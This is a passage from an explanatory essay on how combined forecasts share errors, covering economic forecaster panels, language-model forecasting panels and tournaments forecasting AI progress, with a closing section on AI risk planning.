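| Italy | 0.26 | 0.75 | 5% |
| Japan | 0.33 | 0.66 | 9% |
| United Kingdom | 0.38 | 1.19 | 7% |
| United States | 0.33 | 0.92 | 7% |

These shares are somewhat too low, because the spread varied from month to month and the interquartile range ignores extreme forecasts. But even if we double them, the members shared more than four-fifths of their squared error in every country. Most of this shared error probably came from events that nobody could have known about when making the forecast, such as a change in oil prices.

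The members' errors were therefore much more alike than in the theory section's example, where the correlation was 0.3. As a result, the average was never much more accurate than its members, so its track record creates less false confidence than in that example.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, worked out what the spread leaves out. They split each forecaster's error into a future shock that hits everyone and a part specific to that forecaster. If the two are unrelated, a typical forecaster's error variance is the sum of their variances. The common shock comes after the forecasts, so it can't affect how far apart they are. Only the individual part shows up as disagreement, which gives:

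uncertainty = disagreement + variance of future common shocks

Disagreement among forecasts therefore understates uncertainty most when common shocks are large. In the American row of the table, the spread of forecasts corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, while a typical error was about 0.96 points. Someone who used the spread as a margin of error would have expected errors about a quarter of their actual size.

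Lahiri and Sheng used the Survey of Professional Forecasters to test whether disagreement is a good proxy for uncertainty, and found that the answer depends on how stable the economy is and how far ahead the forecast is. A longer horizon allows more time for shocks that affect all forecasters. Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, made a similar comparison with the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters and found that disagreement and uncertainty moved together very little.

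The missing term in Lahiri and Sheng is the variance that forecasters perceive, so it is itself a forecast, and a whole panel can underestimate it. In May 2021, the American panel's average probabilities for core inflation had a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, calculated roughly from the midpoint of each range. That figure includes disagreement and the common shocks that members thought possible. The median forecast was 2.3 points too low, more than three times that standard deviation.

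Lahiri and Sheng recommend estimating the variance of common shocks with a statistical model that raises its estimate after large errors. This is better than relying on the spread of forecasts alone, but it reacts only after the first large error.

### When the spread widens

Disagreement rises in recessions. Dovern and colleagues found that the interquartile range of growth forecasts was 44 percent wider in recessions than at other times, and that of inflation forecasts about 20 percent wider. In a version they published with the European Central Bank, which includes the recession then under way, the increase for growth and similar variables was still about 40 percent.

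These figures compare the average month inside recessions with the average month outside them, so they don't show whether disagreement rose early enough to give warning. Disagreement that rose only after output had begun to fall would give the same result. Dovern and colleagues cite research on Germany by Jörg Döpke and Ulrich Fritsche that found high disagreement both before and during recessions.

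The best evidence of an early signal comes from Bürgi and Sinclair (2021), *What does forecaster disagreement tell us about the state of the economy?* They used disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters to estimate the probability of an American recession, and found that increases in disagreement helped predict recessions they had not used to fit the model. Once the model included disagreement, adding the panel's mean growth forecast did not change its predictions.

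The test periods began after 1987 and after 1995, so they contained at most three recessions. Bürgi and Sinclair found no such cyclical pattern in disagreement about inflation. Even if the signal is real for American growth, it may not help predict an inflation surge.

Disagreement might rise early because some panel members see a change before others do. In the earlier example, half the panel cuts its growth forecasts by 4 points this month and the other half does so next month. The standard deviation of the forecasts jumps to at least 2 points, then returns to its old level once everyone has revised. The spread doesn't change if nobody sees the change coming.

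Forecasters also disagree for reasons unrelated to news. The abstract of Patton and Timmermann (2010), quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Disagreement Is Far*, attributes the differences mainly to forecasters' models or prior beliefs, rather than to different information, and says that they persist over time. Forecasters on some panels are therefore always far apart, so a change in a panel's spread is more informative than its level. Even a change is ambiguous, because forecasters seem to rely more on their prior beliefs in recessions, which widens the spread even when no one has learned anything new.

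German reunification in October 1990 is one of the few clear regime changes in Dovern and colleagues' data. It temporarily raised disagreement about growth, consumption, investment and unemployment, but not about inflation or interest rates. Politicians had announced reunification beforehand, so forecasters knew a large change was happening and could disagree about its effects.

A narrow spread can also reflect a shared assumption. Dovern and colleagues found that disagreement about inflation was 35 percent lower where central banks were independent, and they suggest that credible policy anchors expectations. This was good for price stability, but it also meant that forecasters agreed because they all expected inflation to return to target. Their agreement therefore didn't show that the forecasts were safe, and the shared assumption failed in 2021.

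Disagreement is also a weak signal. Disagreement about growth rose by 44 percent in recessions, but in the figures that the San Francisco Fed cites, the average error in recession years was more than six times that in recovery years. Recession, monetary policy and the other factors that Dovern and colleagues tried often explained only 10 to 20 percent of the variation in disagreement, so a user who treated every increase in disagreement as a warning would react to a lot of noise.

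### Weights that account for common errors

If members share errors to different degrees, a forecaster may be able to cancel some of the shared error. Lee and Seregina (2024) built a method for this in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*. They start from the European Central Bank's survey, in which forecasters tend to overstate or understate growth together, especially in crises.

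Their model first subtracts each forecaster's estimated average error. It then splits the rest into an individual part and a few common factors, which are movements shared across the whole panel. A forecaster's loading on a factor measures how strongly that forecaster's error responds to it. One or two factors were usually enough. After removing them, the method identifies the few pairs of forecasters whose errors are still linked and treats the other pairs as unrelated. It then calculates the weights that minimize the combined forecast's error, some of which can be negative.

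In an invented example with two forecasters, a common shock with a variance of 1 moves A's error one for one and B's error by one and a half times as much. Each forecaster also has an individual error with a variance of 0.04. Weights of 3 on A and −2 on B cancel the common shock completely but magnify the individual errors. A break then swaps the two forecasters' loadings on the shock.

| Forecast | Mean squared error before the break | After the break, with the same weights |
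|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.04 | 2.29 |
| B alone | 2.29 | 1.04 |
| Simple average | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Weights of 3 and −2 | 0.52 | 6.77 |

The calculated weights are the best choice before the break and by far the worst after it.

Lee and Seregina therefore let both the loadings and the links between forecasters change at a break. They give less weight to observations before the break and choose how much less by testing on past data. In one version, they estimate the date of the break. In another, two regimes can recur, depending on whether growth or inflation, for example, is above its average over the previous four quarters.

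Lee and Seregina tested the method on euro-area forecasts two quarters ahead, with between 46 and 59 forecasters. For growth and inflation, the version that allows for breaks was among the statistically best methods for most lengths of training data. For unemployment, the version without breaks did better, which they attribute to the lack of strong breaks in that series. When the method split off common factors but didn't treat most of the remaining links as zero, it was among the worst they tried, because it had too many links to estimate from too little data.

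These are gains in relative accuracy over the whole test period, so they don't show how large the errors were when a crisis began. In an earlier version of the paper, Lee and Seregina (2023) state that the method deals with breaks that have already happened, not breaks during the forecast period. The panel also included forecasters who had missed up to 45 percent of the rounds. An algorithm filled in the missing answers, which may have made the forecasters look more alike than they were.

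### Why forecasters make the same errors

In their second test, Lee and Seregina made their own 125 forecasts of each of several American series, using a different monthly indicator for each forecast. Accounting for common factors still helped in most cases, but generally by less than it did with the professional panel. They attribute the smaller gain to the variety of indicators, since professionals use similar information. This suggests that shared data cause a good part of the common error.

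The remaining part must have other causes. One may be model structure, since all 125 forecasts came from the same kind of model. Most American Covid-19 case models similarly shared the assumption that people's behaviour would stay fixed. Another may be the training period. Two inflation models with different variables and mathematics can both understate a surge if they were trained on data from the two calm decades before 2020.

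The remedy depends on the cause. New data sources help with the first cause, and adding a forecast with a different structure, such as a break-robust one, helps with the second. For the third, a forecaster can include a model fitted to an older period that contains a similar shock, although such periods may be hard to find. There is no remedy for common news that arrives after everyone has published.

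Herding is a separate cause because it comes from forecasters' incentives. A forecaster herds by reporting a number closer to the consensus than their own best estimate. If every member moves halfway towards the panel's current mean, the spread halves but the mean stays the same, so the panel shows less disagreement than there is, but the consensus is no worse. If members instead move towards last month's consensus, the mean also lags. For example, if last month's consensus was 3 percent and members now privately expect 5 percent on average, moving halfway produces a consensus of 4 percent, and next month's revision will probably be upwards again.

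People with the same information should make similar forecasts, so similarity alone doesn't prove herding. *Who Herds?* (Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati, 2006) uses a test that avoids this problem. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $2.00 a share and an analyst forecasts $2.20. If that is the analyst's honest median estimate, earnings should be above $2.20 about half the time. If the analyst expected $2.40 and shaded the forecast down toward the consensus, earnings will be above $2.20 more than half the time. When an analyst shades a low forecast up toward the consensus, earnings will be below the forecast more than half the time.

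The test averages the results for analysts above the consensus and analysts below it. A surprise that raises every company's earnings makes the first group look as if they herded and the second look as if they exaggerated, so the two effects roughly cancel. Without the averaging, a common surprise at a regime change could be mistaken for herding.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts tended to exaggerate their differences from the consensus, which is the opposite of herding. But Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones, and were more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts. Both findings can be right if career pressure affects mainly newcomers while established analysts want to stand out. Together they make herding a doubtful general explanation for shared error. Exaggeration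 also widens the spread of forecasts, which is another reason not to take the spread at face value.

### Language models as forecasters

Large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, can now make forecasts cheaply enough for anyone to assemble a panel of them. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so they are less independent than they look.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two sets of test questions and a job-application screening task. On one of the sets, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar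 errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

Most of these questions had known answers, so the 60 percent does not measure forecasting error. But the pattern should concern anyone who builds a panel from only the best models, because such a panel gains less from averaging even though each member is more accurate.

Philipp Schoenegger, Indre Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) directly measured a shared bias in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, which pooled twelve models' forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions. The pool's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people, but the models' average forecast was well above 50 percent even though only about half of the events happened. Current models are far stronger than those twelve, so the size of the bias may have changed.

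Similar training dates can also make models fail together. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2025) tested models on questions generated from daily news and found that their accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by about a fifth between 2020 and 2024, as events moved further from their training data. Giving them news articles reduced the problem but didn't remove it. If several leading models' training data ends at about the same date, none of it covers a regime change after that date. The models then depend on the recent news they find, which may come from the same articles.

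Running one model many times helps even less. Suppose the errors of repeated runs have a correlation of 0.95, and those of two equally accurate models have a correlation of 0.7. Averaging five runs of one model reduces its mean squared error by 4 percent, while averaging one run of each model reduces it by 15 percent. Some developers consider error correlation when choosing which models to combine. By spring 2026, the forecasting company Mantic had found that its best mix of four models included one it had trained itself, kept because its errors were less like the others'. Mantic had not yet used the mix for live forecasts.

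There is more evidence for combining model forecasts with human ones. Schoenegger and colleagues gave two models the median forecast of a human crowd. This improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28 percent, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, were more accurate than the firm's AI system, but that a combination of the two was more accurate than the markets alone.

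Adding a less accurate forecast can therefore still improve a combination. If both forecasts are unbiased, some positive weight on the weaker one reduces the combined error whenever the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. For example, if a model's typical error is 1.5 times that of a human panel, adding the model can reduce the error when the correlation is below about 0.67.

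None of these tests isolates a regime change. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining AI with superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments. It quotes the firm's Warren Hatch saying that machines look backward when data are sparse and conditions are changing. The article doesn't test this claim, and Good Judgment sells human forecasts. The inflation forecasts of 2021 are a reason for caution, because human experts also relied on the recent past. People and models probably make somewhat different errors, but both may draw on the same news and the same conventional view.

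### What past forecasts can tell a user

One measure of shared error, calculated from each member's past forecasts, is the mean squared error of the average forecast divided by the members' average mean squared error. A ratio near 1 means that averaging has removed almost none of the error. This ratio is safer than the correlation between members' errors, because the correlation subtracts each member's average error and so misses any bias they share. If a shift leaves every forecast 3 points too low for years, the correlation over those years may still be only 0.3.

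A cruder check is to count how often the outcome falls outside the range of forecasts. If the outcome behaved like one more forecast from a panel of twenty, it would fall outside the range about 2 times in 21. If it does so much more often, the forecasts share large errors or are too close together for some other reason.

Both measures depend on how many breaks the record contains. The next table uses the twenty members from the theory section, whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 and who all miss by an extra 3 points after a shift:

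| Share of the record that follows a shift | Average forecast's squared error as a share of the members' |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 5 percent | 54% |
| 20 percent | 76% |
| All | 93% |

Every row has the same members using the same methods. A user with ten calm years of data would conclude that averaging removes two-thirds of the squared error, but would be badly wrong if a shift came in the eleventh year.

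Calculating the ratio separately for past crises gives a more useful figure, although choosing periods for their large errors exaggerates how much error the members usually share. The record may also contain only one or two crises. Lee and Seregina note that a break is hard to detect near the end of a sample, which is where forecasters always have to look for one.

A user can instead assume a common miss and add its square to the average forecast's usual squared error. For American inflation in Dovern and colleagues' data, the consensus typically missed by a little under 1 point. Adding the square of a common miss as large as the one in 2021, then taking the square root, raises the typical miss to about 2.5 points, however closely the forecasters agree.

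## Tournaments and expert panels on AI progress

Since 2019, researchers have asked several large groups to forecast progress in AI, and enough of the questions now have answers to check the forecasts' accuracy. The groups mostly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests of ability. But this shared error doesn't prove there was a regime change, because forecasters would also underestimate a steady trend if they didn't extrapolate it.

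### AI and climate technology in one tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025.

Three of the 38 concerned AI systems' best scores in 2024 on standard tests, or benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the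 probability that each group gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models drove all four results, so these were not four independent tests. If they had been, we could multiply the probabilities. The superforecasters would then have given all four outcomes together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500, so the experts' forecasts would fit the results 65 times better. If the outcomes were instead certain to occur together, the combined chance could be as high as 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts, a ratio of less than four. The actual dependence between the outcomes lies between these two cases, so the experts did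 better, but by an uncertain margin.

The same superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their AI forecasts. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 32 times the actual amount.

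Domain experts were even further off on climate technology, with medians of $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The two groups were about equally accurate across the resolved questions.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who beats 84 percent of the others. There was weak evidence that the median beat a rule that predicted no change, but it didn't beat a rule that extended the current trend. Individual participants beat neither rule. The Forecasting Research Institute says both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The comparison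 includes questions on subjects other than AI, so it doesn't show that extending the trend would have worked for AI.

### A jump in competition mathematics

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, followed two of the same benchmarks year by year. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of the best scores as of June of each of the next four years. For MATH in 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7 percent. The actual score was 50.3 percent, because a new model, Minerva, had just raised the record from 7 percent.

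The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were slow to adjust to this. In the first stage, around the time Minerva came out, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent, barely above the new record. They raised their forecasts in the second stage. Steinhardt suggests they may have run out of time to update in the first stage, but he also thinks their intuitions were badly calibrated.

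Forecasts made after the jump were much better. In July 2022, Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, predicted the scores for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6 percent, close to the middle of Steinhardt's range, and the Metaculus forecast was similar. The crowd on Hypermind, another forecasting platform, did worse on MMLU. Its median forecast was at one point 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2 percent. The actual score was far outside the crowd's range. This is weak evidence about which platform is best, because it covers only two benchmarks and Steinhardt graded his own forecasts.

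A participant in two of the contests commented on Steinhardt's article that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known for months the score of GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model. Forecasters outside the companies all lacked this kind of information, so averaging their forecasts couldn't supply it.

### Different errors on different measures

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus for an earlier tournament. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress.

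This was because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, as did forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that some of the non-benchmark measures are very informative about AI. For example, one question concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

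The Metaculus forecasts were also not very accurate. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. Questions with more forecasters didn't get better forecasts. Each question had 25 to 100 forecasters, and the theory section's example suggests that most of the gain from averaging comes with fewer than that.

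When the forecasts were too optimistic, they were often far too optimistic. The outcome was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the forecasts were well calibrated, it would fall between the 10th percentile and the median four times as often as below the 10th percentile.

A survey about 2025 covered newer benchmarks and AI companies' revenue. Its 421 respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

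| Measure | Latest value in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

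The median forecast was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change on all six measures, and nearly exact on two. This is the best result so far for a combined forecast of AI progress, although the survey attracted people who expected fast progress. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

The two largest misses had different causes. On Cybench, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills. On revenue, many did extend the trend, assuming that revenue would double or triple in a year. The survey's starting figure was also out of date. But even tripling a better figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion, which is still a large miss because revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

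### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public also take part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's first three rounds.

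The first release wrongly stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning AI that matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. The survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. In the corrected version, the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose it. That share isn't a probability of rapid progress, because a panelist could be sure that progress won't be rapid and still expect some colleagues to disagree.

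In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them. The table gives the experts' answers from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) and those of the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

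| Forecaster | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert at the 25th percentile | – | 10% | 30% |
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Expert at the 75th percentile | – | 50% | 81% |
| Dan Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5 percent, almost identical to the experts' 20.4 percent.

Within a year of the survey, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

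The panel didn't give a forecast for 2026, but its medians for the three dates imply a yearly chance of a solution of about 4 to 6 percent, if that chance is the same every year. If panelists expected AI to keep improving, they must have thought the chance in the first year was lower than that.

The question's rules complicate this, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only if the Clay Mathematics Institute reports a solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication before considering a prize. Mayland read this as almost ruling out a "yes" by the end of 2027. If panelists subtracted two years from each deadline, their medians for 2030 and 2040 imply a yearly chance of just under 7 percent, so the rules don't account for the miss.

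But it could hide the miss from anyone who looks only at the final scores. On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. If that is right, the panel's 10 percent forecast will score well, and Mayland's 2 percent will score even better.

Some panelists had good reasons for higher forecasts. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Experts with high forecasts often cited his statement, and Mayland called it the biggest influence on his own forecast. Hassabis was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, although another company published the solution. But in June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute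 said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems, so a planner would have had to choose between conflicting views.

Experts with low forecasts made two arguments that were reasonable at the time. Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, they said, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career, and AI systems were solving less than 10 percent of the hardest FrontierMath problems. The median gave little weight to the quarter of experts who saw at least an even chance by 2030, just as the median in an epidemic hub can miss a warning in the forecasts of a minority of models.

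A smaller crowd of 17 forecasters was also cautious on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which asked when an AI working independently would solve one and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median answer was December 2035, with a 26.5 percent chance of it happening before 2030.

### How the panel moved in 2026

Some of LEAP's other forecasts also quickly became outdated. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent shortly after the survey closed.

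That result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a combined total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than they had together, though that was still a large improvement for a single model.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by year's end, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's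 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The experts' longer forecast implies a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months is a doubling roughly every seven months. But their median date for reaching 8 hours was 2030, so each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. The superforecasters' median date was 2028, which implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but their forecast doesn't simply extend the recent trend.

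The panel's broader views changed little. LEAP asked in 2025, and again nine months later, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This doesn't prove that they revised too slowly, because a model can do better on benchmarks without affecting society much more.

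The experts also gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. LEAP defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Their median date for this, assuming it happens, was 2050. They gave this forecast four months before the Navier–Stokes solution.

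Later rounds were mostly about the consequences of AI progress. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated risks, including the chance of a global catastrophe, under slow and rapid progress. The median expert also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release because the models were already public.

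The next round, in June and July, was about benefits. The median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Those economies grew by about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. The forecast assumes rapid progress, so it doesn't show whether the panel had come to think it more likely.

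### A regime change or an ignored trend

The two explanations for the misses make different predictions:

| Evidence | If forecasters ignored a steady trend | If there was a regime change |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that extends the past trend | Accurate while people miss | Misses along with the people |
| Timing of the errors | Same direction from the start | Small before some date, large after it |
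| Later forecasts | Improve as soon as people extend the trend | Improve once data from after the change arrive |

To apply these tests, we have to choose a scale. Benchmark scores can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, so steady improvement in ability tends to produce an S-shaped curve. In this invented case, a model's log-odds of solving a problem rise by the same amount every year. The straight-line forecast adds the previous year's gain to the latest score.

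| Year | Score | Straight-line forecast | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | – | – |
| 2 | 4.7% | – | – |
| 3 | 11.9% | 7.7% | 4.2 too low |
| 4 | 26.9% | 19.1% | 7.8 too low |
| 5 | 50.0% | 41.9% | 8.1 too low |
| 6 | 73.1% | 73.1% | None |
| 7 | 88.1% | 96.2% | 8.1 too high |

Ability improves at a constant rate, but the straight-line forecast is too low three years in a row, as it would be after a location shift. Extrapolating the log-odds instead would produce no error. The 2025 survey fits this pattern fairly well. Its forecasts were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, which started at 35 and 24.5 percent, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which started at 71.7 percent.

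The curve doesn't explain the jump on MATH. The rise from 7 to 50.3 percent increased the log-odds by about 2.6, while the rise from 50.3 to 69.6 percent over the next year increased them by only 0.8. A steady trend could still have produced both gains if progress comes in steps, since a record stays flat until someone releases a better model. But a forecaster in 2021 couldn't have estimated the size of that step from the MATH record. The forecasts also improved once the data included the jump, as expected after a regime change.

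Revenue growth also looks more like a change in the trend than a trend that respondents ignored, because it was much faster than the rates they had extrapolated. But one year of unusually fast growth doesn't show that the change will last.

Whether the Millennium problem solutions broke the trend depends on which trend the forecaster extends. Mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years, a rate of 4 percent a year, and the median expert's forecasts implied a yearly chance of about 4 to 7 percent. In effect, the panel extended the human record and raised it a little. Two solutions in three months are a clear break from that record, but they look more like a continuation of AI's own progress in mathematics, which had been fast, from the MATH benchmark to Olympiad gold to FrontierMath.

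Clements and Hendry point out that a break for one economic model may not be a break for another that includes the right variable, and the same applies here. An expert who extended the AI trend would have expected a solution to Navier–Stokes sooner than the panel did, but couldn't have derived the year, because nobody had a tested way to convert FrontierMath scores into a date.

The ignored-trend explanation best fits some of the benchmark misses, especially Cybench, while a regime change better fits the jump on MATH and the growth in revenue. The published results don't show which explanation better fits the other outcomes in the 2022 tournament.

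Adding a mechanical trend forecast to the panel would have helped with Cybench but done little for MATH in 2022, when the trend forecast was also far too low.

### How few independent tests there are

The evidence covers 13 questions: four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament, six from the survey about 2025, and three from LEAP, on mathematics, programming and task length. Nearly all of them depend on the same few companies' language models, so forecast errors on different questions can share a cause. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, an illustrative figure, the theory section's formula would count the 13 questions as fewer than two independent ones. Steinhardt's results add little because MATH and MMLU were also in the tournament.

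The subjects overlap too. MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all test mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer. A method that improves mathematical reasoning would improve results on all four, and the resulting forecast errors might be a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts about AI in medicine or manufacturing.

Early results from long-range questions also tend to reveal forecasts that were too low before those that were too high. If a panel forecasts that AI will reach 33 percent on a test by 2030, a higher score can prove the forecast too low at any time, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. The LEAP forecasts already proven wrong are therefore mostly ones that were too cautious, and the panel may still prove too optimistic on others.

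The Olympiad question has a similar problem, since it had an answer by 2025 only because AI had reached gold level. Excluding it raises the superforecasters' average probability for the AI outcomes from 9.7 to 12.2 percent, and the experts' from 24.6 to 30 percent. The other three questions had fixed dates, so this selection doesn't explain the forecasters' misses on them.

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the domain experts 9 percent.

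## Using combined forecasts in AI risk planning

Governments and AI companies already use forecasts to plan for AI risk, and the most official forecasts come from a small group of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins explains that the report gives decision-makers scenarios and forecasts but makes no specific policy recommendations. The scenarios and forecasts draw on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

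The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) contains four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. Its acknowledgements thank members of the Safety Report's writing team for their input, as well as Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report. If the two publications agree, a minister should therefore count them as little more than one source, much like the IMF and private consensus forecasts of economic growth.

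AI companies use forecasts in their safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do as its models become more capable. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of severe risk, including AI that can do machine-learning research. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for the same risk. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model crosses this threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. A forecast alone can therefore trigger it.

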